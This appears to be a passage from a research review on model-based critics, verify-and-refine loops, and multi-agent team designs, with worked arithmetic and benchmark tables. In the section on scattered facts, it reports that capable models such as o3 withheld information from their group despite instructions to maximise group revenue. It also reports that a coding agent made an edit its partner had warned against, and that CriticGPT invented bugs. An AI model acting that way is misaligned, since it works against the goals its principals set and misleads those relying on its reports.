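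A reader can check a research proof line by line without being able to invent it, but mathematicians leave many steps and conventions unstated, which makes their proofs harder to check. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a model-based checker that failed in three runs to validate a sound research proof. When the researchers supplied an assumption that the proof had left implicit, along with a sketch of the solution, the checker wrongly flagged one step, then withdrew the objection.

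A critic can also look useful just because it can answer the questions well itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests for this by having the critic answer each question on its own. On TempCompass, a set of questions about videos, a critic called Muse chose among answers from a 27-billion-parameter model. Its choices scored 1.08 points lower than its own answers, so generating the other model's answers wasted computation. Choosing beat the critic's own answers with a stronger critic on the same questions, and with Muse on another video test. Any study that pairs a weak generator with a strong critic needs this control, and few of the studies below have it.

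### What a critic's mistakes cost

Suppose a generator solves 20% of problems, and a critic accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the critic accepts 18 of the 20 right solutions and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted solutions (18 of 26) are right. It takes about four attempts on average to get one accepted solution.

Now suppose the critic shares the generator's blind spots and accepts 40% of wrong solutions. It still accepts 18 right ones, but now 32 wrong ones with them, and only 36% of what it accepts is right. In general, if $p$ is the share of attempts that are right, $t$ the share of right ones the critic accepts and $f$ the share of wrong ones it accepts, then

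$$\text{share of accepted answers that are right}=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

| Critic (generator right 20% of the time) | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Accepted answers that are right | Attempts per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its own mistakes | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3.8 |
| Shares the generator's blind spots | 90% | 40% | 36% | 2.0 |
| Never passes an error | 90% | 0% | 100% | 5.6 |

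When most attempts are wrong, a critic's most harmful errors are false acceptances. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these from false rejections, so a critic that rejected every answer in the example would be 80% accurate but useless. Lu and colleagues therefore measure verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's own accuracy. In the example, it is 49 points for the better critic and 16 for the worse one. They tested the measure on 144 pairs of models by letting a generator try up to ten times until the critic accepted an answer, and it predicted the actual improvement well.

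Verifier gain compares several attempts and checks with a single answer, so it is not an exchange effect. If a check uses as much compute as an attempt, getting one acceptance from the better critic takes nearly eight calls, and the fair comparison is a vote over eight answers. The vote tends to fail when one wrong answer is more common than the right one, and the critic has the advantage in those cases. Voting doesn't work for proofs, because no two are alike.

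Repeating the check, as Huang and Yang do, can help a great deal or not at all. If the better critic makes its mistakes at random, a wrong answer passes five checks once in 100,000 tries and a right one passes 59% of the time, so almost every accepted answer is right. Suppose the worse critic never detects the flaw in 30% of wrong answers, and accepts one in seven of the other wrong answers by chance. Five checks remove almost all the chance acceptances but none of the undetectable flaws, and they reject 41% of right answers, compared with 10% for a single check. The share of accepted answers that are right falls from 36% to 33%.

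An exact checker avoids the problem. A proof checker is an ordinary program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a loop in which one agent writes a proof, the checker Coq tests it, and a second agent uses any error message to repair it. The loop proved all 4,257 lemmas of its target library in about 16 days without human help. Even if the generator is wrong nearly every time, the proofs that the checker accepts will be valid. The remaining risk is that the formal statement isn't the one somebody wanted proved.

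### Self-correction and CriticGPT

Early enthusiasm for critique came from experiments in which a model reviewed its own answer. The researchers had used the answer key to stop the review loop as soon as the answer was right. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which also reran the first debate experiment, tested OpenAI's models of the time with and without the key and showed that much of the reported gain had come from using it.

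| | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| after two rounds of its own feedback | 74.7% | 41.8% |
| with the answer key deciding when to stop | 84.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| after two rounds of its own feedback | 89.0% | 80.0% |
| with the answer key deciding when to stop | 97.5% | 85.5% |

As in the debates that used an answer key, guessing could explain much of the gain. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so after a wrong answer, two guesses among the remaining four would fix half the errors. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table. Without the key, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answers on GSM8K, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. Self-correction used five calls and did worse than a single call, so Huang and colleagues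 could reject a gain without matching budgets.

The same paper found another source of false gains in the prompts. In a writing task that required including a list of given concepts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 with the original instructions. When the first prompt included the full requirements, the first draft scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered it to 75.1. The earlier gain came from feedback that supplied instructions the first prompt should have included.

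These results describe models from 2023. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of newer open models, which often corrected them before finishing the answer. Lu and colleagues searched responses for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The models that already checked themselves gained almost nothing from a separate check by the same model. Models now get part of the benefit of a critique loop within a single run, so single-model evaluations measure that part.

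*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that developers have largely accepted the negative result. Almost every new system in the survey ties its critique to an outside signal, such as the result of running the code or the text of a source.

In other early work, researchers trained critics to help people. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find faults in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rate highly. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than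 the reviewers, who typically spent 50 minutes on each example.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and its longer critiques listed more real bugs and more imaginary ones. Reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. No exact checker judged the critiques. The experiment measured the quality of the critiques, so it did not need a budget of independent attempts. It did not measure how much the code would have improved if a model had revised it.

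### Verify-and-refine loops in mathematics

Huang and Yang's loop solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. They compared this with an independent test by the evaluation project MathArena, in which each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and picked the most promising for human grading. In that test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang switched off all tools, including code and web search, so the loop had no exact checker.

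This is a more demanding baseline than one quick answer, but the budgets aren't matched, because Huang and Yang ran the loop an unspecified number of times on each problem. The loop also let Gemini 2.5 Pro reason beyond its limit of 32,768 tokens per call. Its first draft nearly always used them all, and each later step came with a new allowance. A model that could reason for longer in one run might have gained some of the same benefit, just as the advantage of debating groups shrank once their members could reason at length. MathArena later confirmed the gain on a university contest, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% alone, but the budgets were again unequal.

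*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method on a much larger scale. The program started each hard problem with 64 proofs and had the model write 64 critiques of each, 4,096 in all, before the first revision. In every round it kept the 64 best-scoring proofs, paired each with eight critiques, favoring those that reported faults, and had the model write a revised proof for each pair. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. The loop used no proof checker, and Shao and colleagues didn't test how well independent proofs alone would have done with the same computation.

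In 2026 developers applied these loops to open problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's Aletheia as a cycle between a generator, a verifier and a reviser. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Aletheia solved four open problems posed by Paul Erdős, out of 700 in the study, without human help. It also had six solutions accepted in First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. An internal OpenAI model solved about five of the same ten. The two systems have different base models, so this difference is no evidence of whether the loop helped.

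*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of a critic's errors on research problems. Its system solved five of 18 research projects from working mathematicians. In the runs that used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, the verifier examined 214 proofs and accepted 17, and the mathematicians agreed with all 17. If the cases were independent, a verifier that was wrong in up to 16% of its acceptances could still get this result by luck. The figure also doesn't measure how many sound proofs the verifier rejected. Still, reading 17 proofs is far less work for an expert than reading 214.

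On two of the solved problems, An and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 Pro five single attempts per problem, and all ten left out essential steps. Those ten attempts cost far less than QED's runs on the two problems, which came to about $1,000 and $200. A simpler version of QED, which only alternated between writing and checking, also failed on both problems. The model kept abandoning its strategy whenever a step proved hard. The full system, which used no proof checker, succeeded after a separate agent set a plan in advance, so in these cases the design needed critique, but critique alone was not enough.

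In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report an independent test, run in June 2026, of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses (programs that call public models many times) on ten new problems. About 30 mathematicians graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and seven problems received at least one passing solution. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a harness can improve on the models it calls, but at a substantial cost, and they set no limit on tokens. Referees found that many proofs worked out routine steps in detail but glossed over the hardest one, and that citations were often wrong or missing even though the harnesses tried to check them. A language model acting as a critic can be misled by the generator's fluent writing.

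A proof checker can give the final verdict when someone has translated the mathematics into formal language. OpenAI did this in August 2026 for its unreleased model Astra, publishing machine-checkable certificates for results on ten open problems. Systems in this area that work in ordinary prose still rely on models, and ultimately on people, to check the work. *Turing Agent* (2026) notes that two recent agents store intermediate claims for later use once a language model has approved them. Many later steps can then depend on one mistaken approval.

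### The same model or a different one

The arithmetic gives a clear reason to use a different model as critic, since a critic that shares the generator's blind spots lets more wrong answers through. Lu and colleagues' data support this. Models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from a critic in the same model family, and most from a critic in another family. The more a generator's solutions resembled the critic's own, the more wrong ones the critic accepted.

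Capability may explain part of this, because a strong model that checks solutions from other families is often checking weaker models, which make more obvious mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and each other's answers to hard mathematics problems. All three found errors most easily in the answers from Claude, the weakest of them. Gemini and GPT-5 were both worst at finding errors in Gemini's answers, so Gemini's trouble with its own answers may not be evidence of a blind spot. Claude marked almost everything as correct, regardless of which model wrote it.

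*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, separates these explanations. It takes only wrong answers from six models and has all six judge each one. It then uses a statistical model to adjust for how lenient each critic is and how convincing each generator's errors are, and estimates the effect that remains when critic and generator are the same model. Models still accepted their own errors more readily. Shared gaps in knowledge or a familiar style of answer could explain this.

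*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared critics that were given the same number of reviews. The test used 30 pieces of code and documentation written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh instances of Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheap outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude on its own work. Song matched the number of calls but not the number of tokens, and did not use unit tests. The records of Claude's reviews are less reliable than the others because they lack the raw output.

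QED suggests that the checker need not be a different model. In early versions, An and colleagues had one model write and check proofs in separate calls, and it passed too many subtle errors. The later run with no false acceptances still used a single model, GPT-5.5, for both jobs. By then the verifier received only the problem and the finished proof, checked citations and logic in separate stages, and compared the proved statement with the original word by word. An and colleagues didn't isolate which change mattered. A developer with only one strong model should probably improve the checking procedure before adding a weaker model for variety.

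### Whether revision adds anything to selection

Some of the gains from critique come only from picking out good answers that the generator would have produced anyway. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a small set of unit tests filtered candidate programs for 200 tasks, and a critic then chose among the survivors. The critic raised the share of tasks solved from 33.5% to 42.5%. It could not have exceeded 44.0% without new programs, because none of the surviving programs for the other tasks was correct.

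Revising an answer and sampling again both produce new answers, so a fair test gives the two methods equal computation. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a loop of step-by-step critique and rewriting with a vote among sampled answers that used the same amount of computation. The loop scored 5.0 points higher on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 8.3 points higher on a programming benchmark. Its lead on competition mathematics was less clear.

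In the same study, detailed comments from the critic did better on all three tests than comments on the final answer alone. The content of the comments therefore seems to matter, since detail would have made no difference if the critic only triggered another attempt. However, the scores favour the loop because they come from whichever number of rounds worked best on each test. A critic stronger than the generator can also raise the scores by passing on pieces of a solution, which is a real effect of exchange but requires a better model to be available.

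Evidence from a different kind of task supports this. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares two ways of using computation to make simulated test scenarios look like real use, either running more rounds of critique and revision or generating more candidates to choose from. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, more rounds raised the realism score substantially, while more candidates hardly raised it. Splitting the same amount of computation between the two did worse than using it all for revision. However, the score measures how natural a scenario looks, and it may be easier for models to polish a text than to repair an argument. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation in which revision improved fluency and style much more reliably than faithfulness to the original.

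Shao and colleagues found that both revising proofs and selecting among them improved results. They ran 32 separate chains of revision on each problem in a set from the 2024 IMO shortlist. The average proof improved as they allowed more rounds, up to eight, and the proof that the model itself rated highest was better still. DeepSeek's own critic scored the proofs, and longer chains used more tokens, so the experiment supports revision but did not measure its advantage over fresh attempts.

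### Critics as a source of training reward

DeepSeek also used its critic to train the generator. Human experts first scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the critic earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. But a critic could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score even if it reported errors that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second critic to judge whether the reported errors existed. When they added its verdicts to the reward, the average quality of the first critic's reports, as measured by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed equally accurate.

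The generator had to write a proof and then assess it. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the assessment made up the other 24%. A generator that wrote a worthless proof could still receive 0.24 if it accurately explained the faults, but received nothing if it called the proof perfect. Before this training, the generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. Afterwards it could critique its own proofs, so a single model could run the whole search described above.

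In the last two rounds of training, groups of critics replaced the human graders. A proof got full marks if no critic could substantiate a fault in it. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment. But if every copy of the critic missed a flaw, the flawed proof would enter the training data as an example of good mathematics.

Smaller experiments show how much of such a gain one model keeps when it works alone. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a helpful critic that pointed out mistakes in its wrong solutions and a misleading critic that invented mistakes in its correct ones. The model earned reward for correcting real errors and for standing by correct work, which a program judged by comparing its answers with the known ones. After two rounds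 of training, the model working alone scored 51.7% on a set of 500 competition problems, up from 49.4%. Taking a vote over 32 answers from the original model raised the score much more, to 63.4%, but required generating 32 answers to every problem.

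## Teams: divided information and divided work

In most debates and critique loops, every instance can see the whole problem. In some teams, the members hold different facts, so none can work out the answer without hearing from the others. Team members may also divide the work, even if they all have the same facts. Communicating can then save effort or waste it, depending on how easily the task can be split into separate parts.

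### When a message can carry new evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a limit on what messages can add. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X_{\text{shared}}$ the material that every agent sees, and $X_1,\dots,X_K$ the material that only agents 1 to $K$ see. *Mutual information*, written $I$, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, and the vertical bar means "given what is already known". If $H$ is the full transcript of the agents' messages, then

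$$I(Y;H\mid X_{\text{shared}})\;\le\;I(Y;X_1,\dots,X_K\mid X_{\text{shared}}).$$

The agents produce the transcript from their evidence and from random choices unrelated to the answer, so the transcript can't reveal more about the answer than the evidence does. If all the agents have the same evidence, an ideal reasoner who also had it would learn nothing about the answer from the transcript, however long the agents talked.

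Real models fall short of that ideal, so messages can still help them by providing extra computation. The proposition also excludes outside tools, since a web search or a test run can bring in evidence that no agent had at the start.

When agents hold different evidence, messages can give an agent information that extra computation can't. Suppose each of three agents sees one coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and the group must say whether the sum is odd. An agent that knows only its own toss has a 50% chance of being right. Learning a second toss doesn't improve its chances, because the third is equally likely to make the sum odd or even. An agent that knows all three tosses knows the answer. In the terms of the proposition, the three tosses jointly carry one bit of information about the answer, but any one or two of them carry none.

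A vote among these agents would be no more accurate than a coin toss, no matter how many times each agent answered independently. Two short messages to the third agent raise accuracy from 50% to 100%, and this gain is an exchange effect.

A single agent that saw all three tosses would also answer correctly, without any messages. A group with divided information therefore needs two comparisons. Comparing it with a vote among members who can't communicate shows how much accuracy the group gains by communicating, and comparing it with one agent that has all the facts shows how much accuracy the group loses because its information is divided.

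### Facts scattered across a group

Human groups are poor at pooling what their members know. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested this in 1985 with a task called a *hidden profile*, in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong option, while facts scattered among the members favour the right one. A group succeeds only if its members mention their private facts and the others give those facts enough weight to overturn the early consensus.

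Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports such a test on several Claude models. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then voted. Each model played 400 episodes. In groups of Claude Mythos 5, the most capable model tested, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of episodes, compared with only 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, whichever model it was.

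If four members each voted by coin toss, the right option would get at least three votes 31% of the time. Most of these groups did little better than that, and some did worse. Weak reasoning about the choice itself can't explain the failure, since the same models solved it easily when they had all the facts. Anthropic did not report a vote without discussion, but such a vote should usually fail, because the shared facts favor the wrong option. Most of Mythos 5's success therefore probably came from discussion, although the agents still did worse together than one agent would have with all the facts.

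Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own hidden-profile test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, and included the controls that Anthropic's lacked. Each problem had four candidates, rated from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. All five agents saw the same four criteria, which favoured a decoy. The other six favoured the best candidate, and each agent saw only two of them. The decoy led by 6 points on the criteria each agent saw, but the best candidate led by 38 points to 32 across all ten. For example, the decoy could be 12 points ahead across the four shared criteria and 3 points behind on each of the other six. An agent who saw two of those six would put the decoy ahead by 12 − 6 = 6 points, but across all ten criteria it would be behind by 18 − 12 = 6.

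| Llama 3.1 8B, 200 problems | Tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One call with all the facts | 777 | 92.5% |
| Vote over 5 answers from separate views | 3,965 | 7.7% |
| Vote over 30 answers from separate views | 23,002 | 1.0% |
| Debate, 5 agents, 3 rounds | 23,604 | 18.2% |
| Placebo debate, with messages about other problems | 34,819 | 24.8% |
| Random choice among four candidates | – | 25.0% |

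A larger vote did worse, as it must when the most likely answer is wrong. Debate beat a vote with almost the same number of tokens by 17 points. This doesn't show a large benefit from the exchange, because the placebo did better than the debate, and random guessing would have too.

The discussion transcripts suggest why irrelevant messages did better than relevant ones. Nearly 79% of the first answers named the decoy. When all four of an agent's peers also named it, the agent abandoned the decoy only 4.4% of the time in a real debate, compared with 63% in the placebo debate. Every problem uses the same four names, so a message about another problem can favor any of them and break up the false consensus. The placebo also used 48% more tokens, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the result shows that beating a vote is weak evidence that agents have pooled their facts, because anything that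 gets them to abandon a shared mistake will also improve their answers.

Agents mentioned about 63% of their private criteria, but groups shared all of them in only 6% of problems. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, did even worse. It solved all 50 problems when it had the full evidence but none in debate. 94% of the text it wrote was private reasoning that its peers couldn't read. A model that thinks at length before speaking may leave the decisive fact in its private reasoning.

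HiddenBench, a larger test that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites, found a similar gap across 15 models. Groups with the facts divided among their members reached 30.1% accuracy, while a single agent with all the facts reached 80.7%.

Some models withhold information even when sharing it would not disadvantage them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers automated one side of the agents' communication. They found that several capable models were withholding information, and that small incentives for sharing improved these models' results. Other models tried to cooperate but did it badly, and an explicit protocol roughly doubled their performance.

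A group would pool more facts if its members believed whatever they heard, but they would then be easy to mislead. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar by comparing them, but nobody had warned it that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Mythos 5 therefore did best both at accepting a surprising fact from an honest peer and at rejecting a false one. Telling agents to trust peers more, or less, would help with one of these and hurt the other.

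Developers can avoid most of these failures by putting all the facts into one context, unless the material exceeds the context window or the agents have to gather the facts in different places as they go. In those cases, someone has to divide the work.

### Dividing the work

The largest controlled comparison of ways to divide work comes from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks that require many steps and the use of tools. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and one of five architectures:

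- a single agent;
- *independent* agents, which work separately and whose outputs a program strings together without comparing them;
- a *centralized* team, in which an orchestrator hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them;
- a *decentralized* team, in which all the agents debate with one another;
- a *hybrid* team, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between members.

Every system used the same prompts and tools and had the same budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. The last two columns of the table show the change relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

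| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
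| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

The +80.8% and −70.0% are the extremes of the whole study. Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, the change was −0.3%.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these tasks one after another and tends to run out of steps. Crafting an item in Minecraft is harder to divide because it takes a few steps in a fixed order. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material and crafted a wall in three turns. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, but the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work to do. Centralized teams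 took about 28 turns on average, compared with 7 for a single agent.

Much of the gain in financial analysis came without any conversation. Independent agents scored about 55%, so dividing the problem among separate agents accounts for roughly 20 of the centralized team's 28 points, and the orchestrator for about 8. The comparison matched reasoning tokens but not total tokens. By Kim and colleagues' figures, a single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as a centralized team, although their overall success rates were nearly equal, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens in total. A buyer who cares about results on financial questions may accept that, but neither the 28 points nor the 8 can be treated as the effect of exchange between agents at an equal token budget.

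The study's most quoted figures are that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with a central check amplified them 4.4 times. These factors estimate, from the tokens in the execution records, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They can't be ratios of wrong answers, because a single agent already fails on more than half the tasks. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent agents on 63.0% and centralized teams on 53.7%, so the failure rates of the two kinds of team were only 1.18 and 1.01 times that of a single agent. The central check did prevent losses, but centralized teams still did no better than one agent.

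Independent agents were also an unusually weak control, because their outputs were never compared or put to a vote. Their poor results are therefore little evidence of how well separate agents would do with a majority vote or a program that tested their work.

Programming work is hard to divide when its parts depend on one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes CooperBench, a set of more than 650 programming tasks in which two agents each write part of the code and can message each other. A program then merges and tests the two parts. The best agents lost nearly half their capability when they shared the work, and being able to send messages made almost no difference. In one exchange, an agent warned that a planned edit would cause a conflict, and its partner acknowledged the plan in detail but made the edit anyway. The researchers had picked tasks that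 were likely to produce conflicts, so pairs may do better on ordinary projects. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) also found that models that do well alone often do worse when they collaborate.

Adding more agents soon stops helping. Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications with the model Kimi K2 Turbo. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents, but total token use rose with every increase in team size. Token use doesn't measure software quality, so teams of eight don't necessarily write the best software.

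### The reported ceiling at 45%

Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop paying off once a single agent is right more than about 45% of the time. They derived this figure from a statistical model that predicts a system's score from its properties. In the model, the benefit of adding agents depends on $P$, the single agent's accuracy, measured in standard deviations from the average. It vanishes when

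$$0.040-0.236\,P=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P\approx 0.17,$$

which they convert to an accuracy of about 45%. The rule then correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

The first number in the equation is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even with the second number held fixed, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below average to 0.66 above. All the results come from only six benchmarks, and scores on the same benchmark tend to rise and fall together. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the second number was no longer statistically significant. The single agent's accuracy remained a significant predictor of a system's score, but that mostly means that teams of good models tend to score well, and it does not show when a team will outperform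 one of its members.

The benchmark averages don't follow the rule closely either. Decentralized teams gained 5.6% on WorkBench, where a single agent scores 62.9%, and centralized teams lost 19.2% on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent scores 34.4%. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version of the paper published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, calls the threshold a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

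Sajjadi Mohammadabadi raises further objections. A single agent that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points, so gains would shrink at high accuracy even if coordination had no overhead. Single-agent accuracy also varied with the benchmark and the model, either of which could be the real cause. The results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench rest on 20 tasks per combination, so they are uncertain by about 20 points either way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also looked for a break near 45% in the results of the published studies he audited and found none.

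Comparing a gain with the baseline used to calculate it creates a subtler problem. If a single agent has bad luck on 20 tasks, its measured accuracy is too low and the team's measured lead is too large. Good luck has the opposite effect. Luck alone would therefore make weak baselines coincide with large gains. Yang and Shi (2026) avoided this in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* by measuring each model's capability on different tasks from those used to measure the gain.

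They tested the 45% rule in a setting that Kim and colleagues had not covered. In about 7,950 simulated conversations, agents served customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company under a written policy. The team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and an adviser on the policy. A cap based on the single agent's token use limited how many tokens the whole team could write.

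The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. Over the 12 combinations in the main analysis, it trailed by an average of 28 points (95% interval 12 to 44). It lost by 13 and 22 points in the two combinations where the rule predicted a benefit. With no budget limit, it tied at best, and used 5.5 times as many tokens. Yang and Shi detected no reduction in wrongful changes to the records, which the separation of roles should have prevented. Other failures took a new form, with the team running out of budget or doing nothing.

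A design fault accounts for some of this. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi's preregistered plan called for a repair and a rerun, but they built the repair without rerunning the full test. Changing the model that played the customer also turned the one tie into a 10-point gain for the team. Their data were too noisy to show whether a team's benefit declines as models improve, so they don't refute a ceiling, but they show that a team doesn't always help when accuracy is below 45%.

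### A search for software flaws

Looking for security flaws suits a team better than most tasks do, because agents can search different files without waiting for one another. Anthropic compared two ways of doing it. In the first, it gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and told them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's reports. A separate agent decided which reports were valid and new. In the second, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. These are the results for the model Claude Mythos Preview:

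| | 45 agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| The same, counting only flaws in core directories | about 5 | 3.2 |

The last row is included because the two methods searched different parts of the code. Anthropic had told the independent agents to concentrate on each project's core directories, while the communicating agents could look anywhere and made roughly half of their finds elsewhere. The team's nearly 13-fold lead therefore consists of a factor of about four from using more tokens, a factor of about two from searching more widely, and a remaining factor of about 1.5. That remaining factor could be due to chance, since one side found only 21 flaws, and Anthropic describes the yields in the core code as comparable.

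A comparable yield makes sense because agents reading different files have little to tell each other: a flaw in one file is seldom a clue to a flaw in another. The forum could still help agents avoid duplicate work and find promising places to look. Agents in the team built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such coordination to outperform uncoordinated search in future.

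The experiment can't show how much the forum contributed. Measuring that would require a third group of 45 agents with the same freedom to search anywhere, the same review of findings and 27 million tokens, but no way to communicate. A single agent can also decide where to look, so the flaws found outside the core directories may not have come from communication. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a communicating team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

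Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but the benefit is lopsided. The team found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, so running the independent search as well would have added just 9 to its 266. The small overlap says more about how many flaws remained. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same calculation here, with about 133 flaws from the team in the core directories, gives

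$$\frac{133\times 21}{12}\approx 233$$

flaws in that code, of which the two searches together had found about 142. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Since both searches probably found the easy ones first, the true number is likely to be higher. A large remaining stock would also explain why the team was still finding flaws at a steady rate when the run ended.

### How coordination changes with model generation

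Building one large program requires agents to fit their work together, so Anthropic used it as a harder test. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent again had its own machine and access to a forum, and the team shared a store of code. To add work to the main version, an agent submitted a *pull request*, a proposed change that someone must merge. Anthropic tried three sets of instructions, including one that named a chief executive to hand out assignments, but the choice made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace too fast or too slow for human players.

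The models nevertheless worked together in very different ways. With 80 agents, the teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, mainly because their agents avoided each other's files. The typical agent wrote nearly all of every file it worked on. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both merged most of its changes and worked extensively on files that other agents had written.

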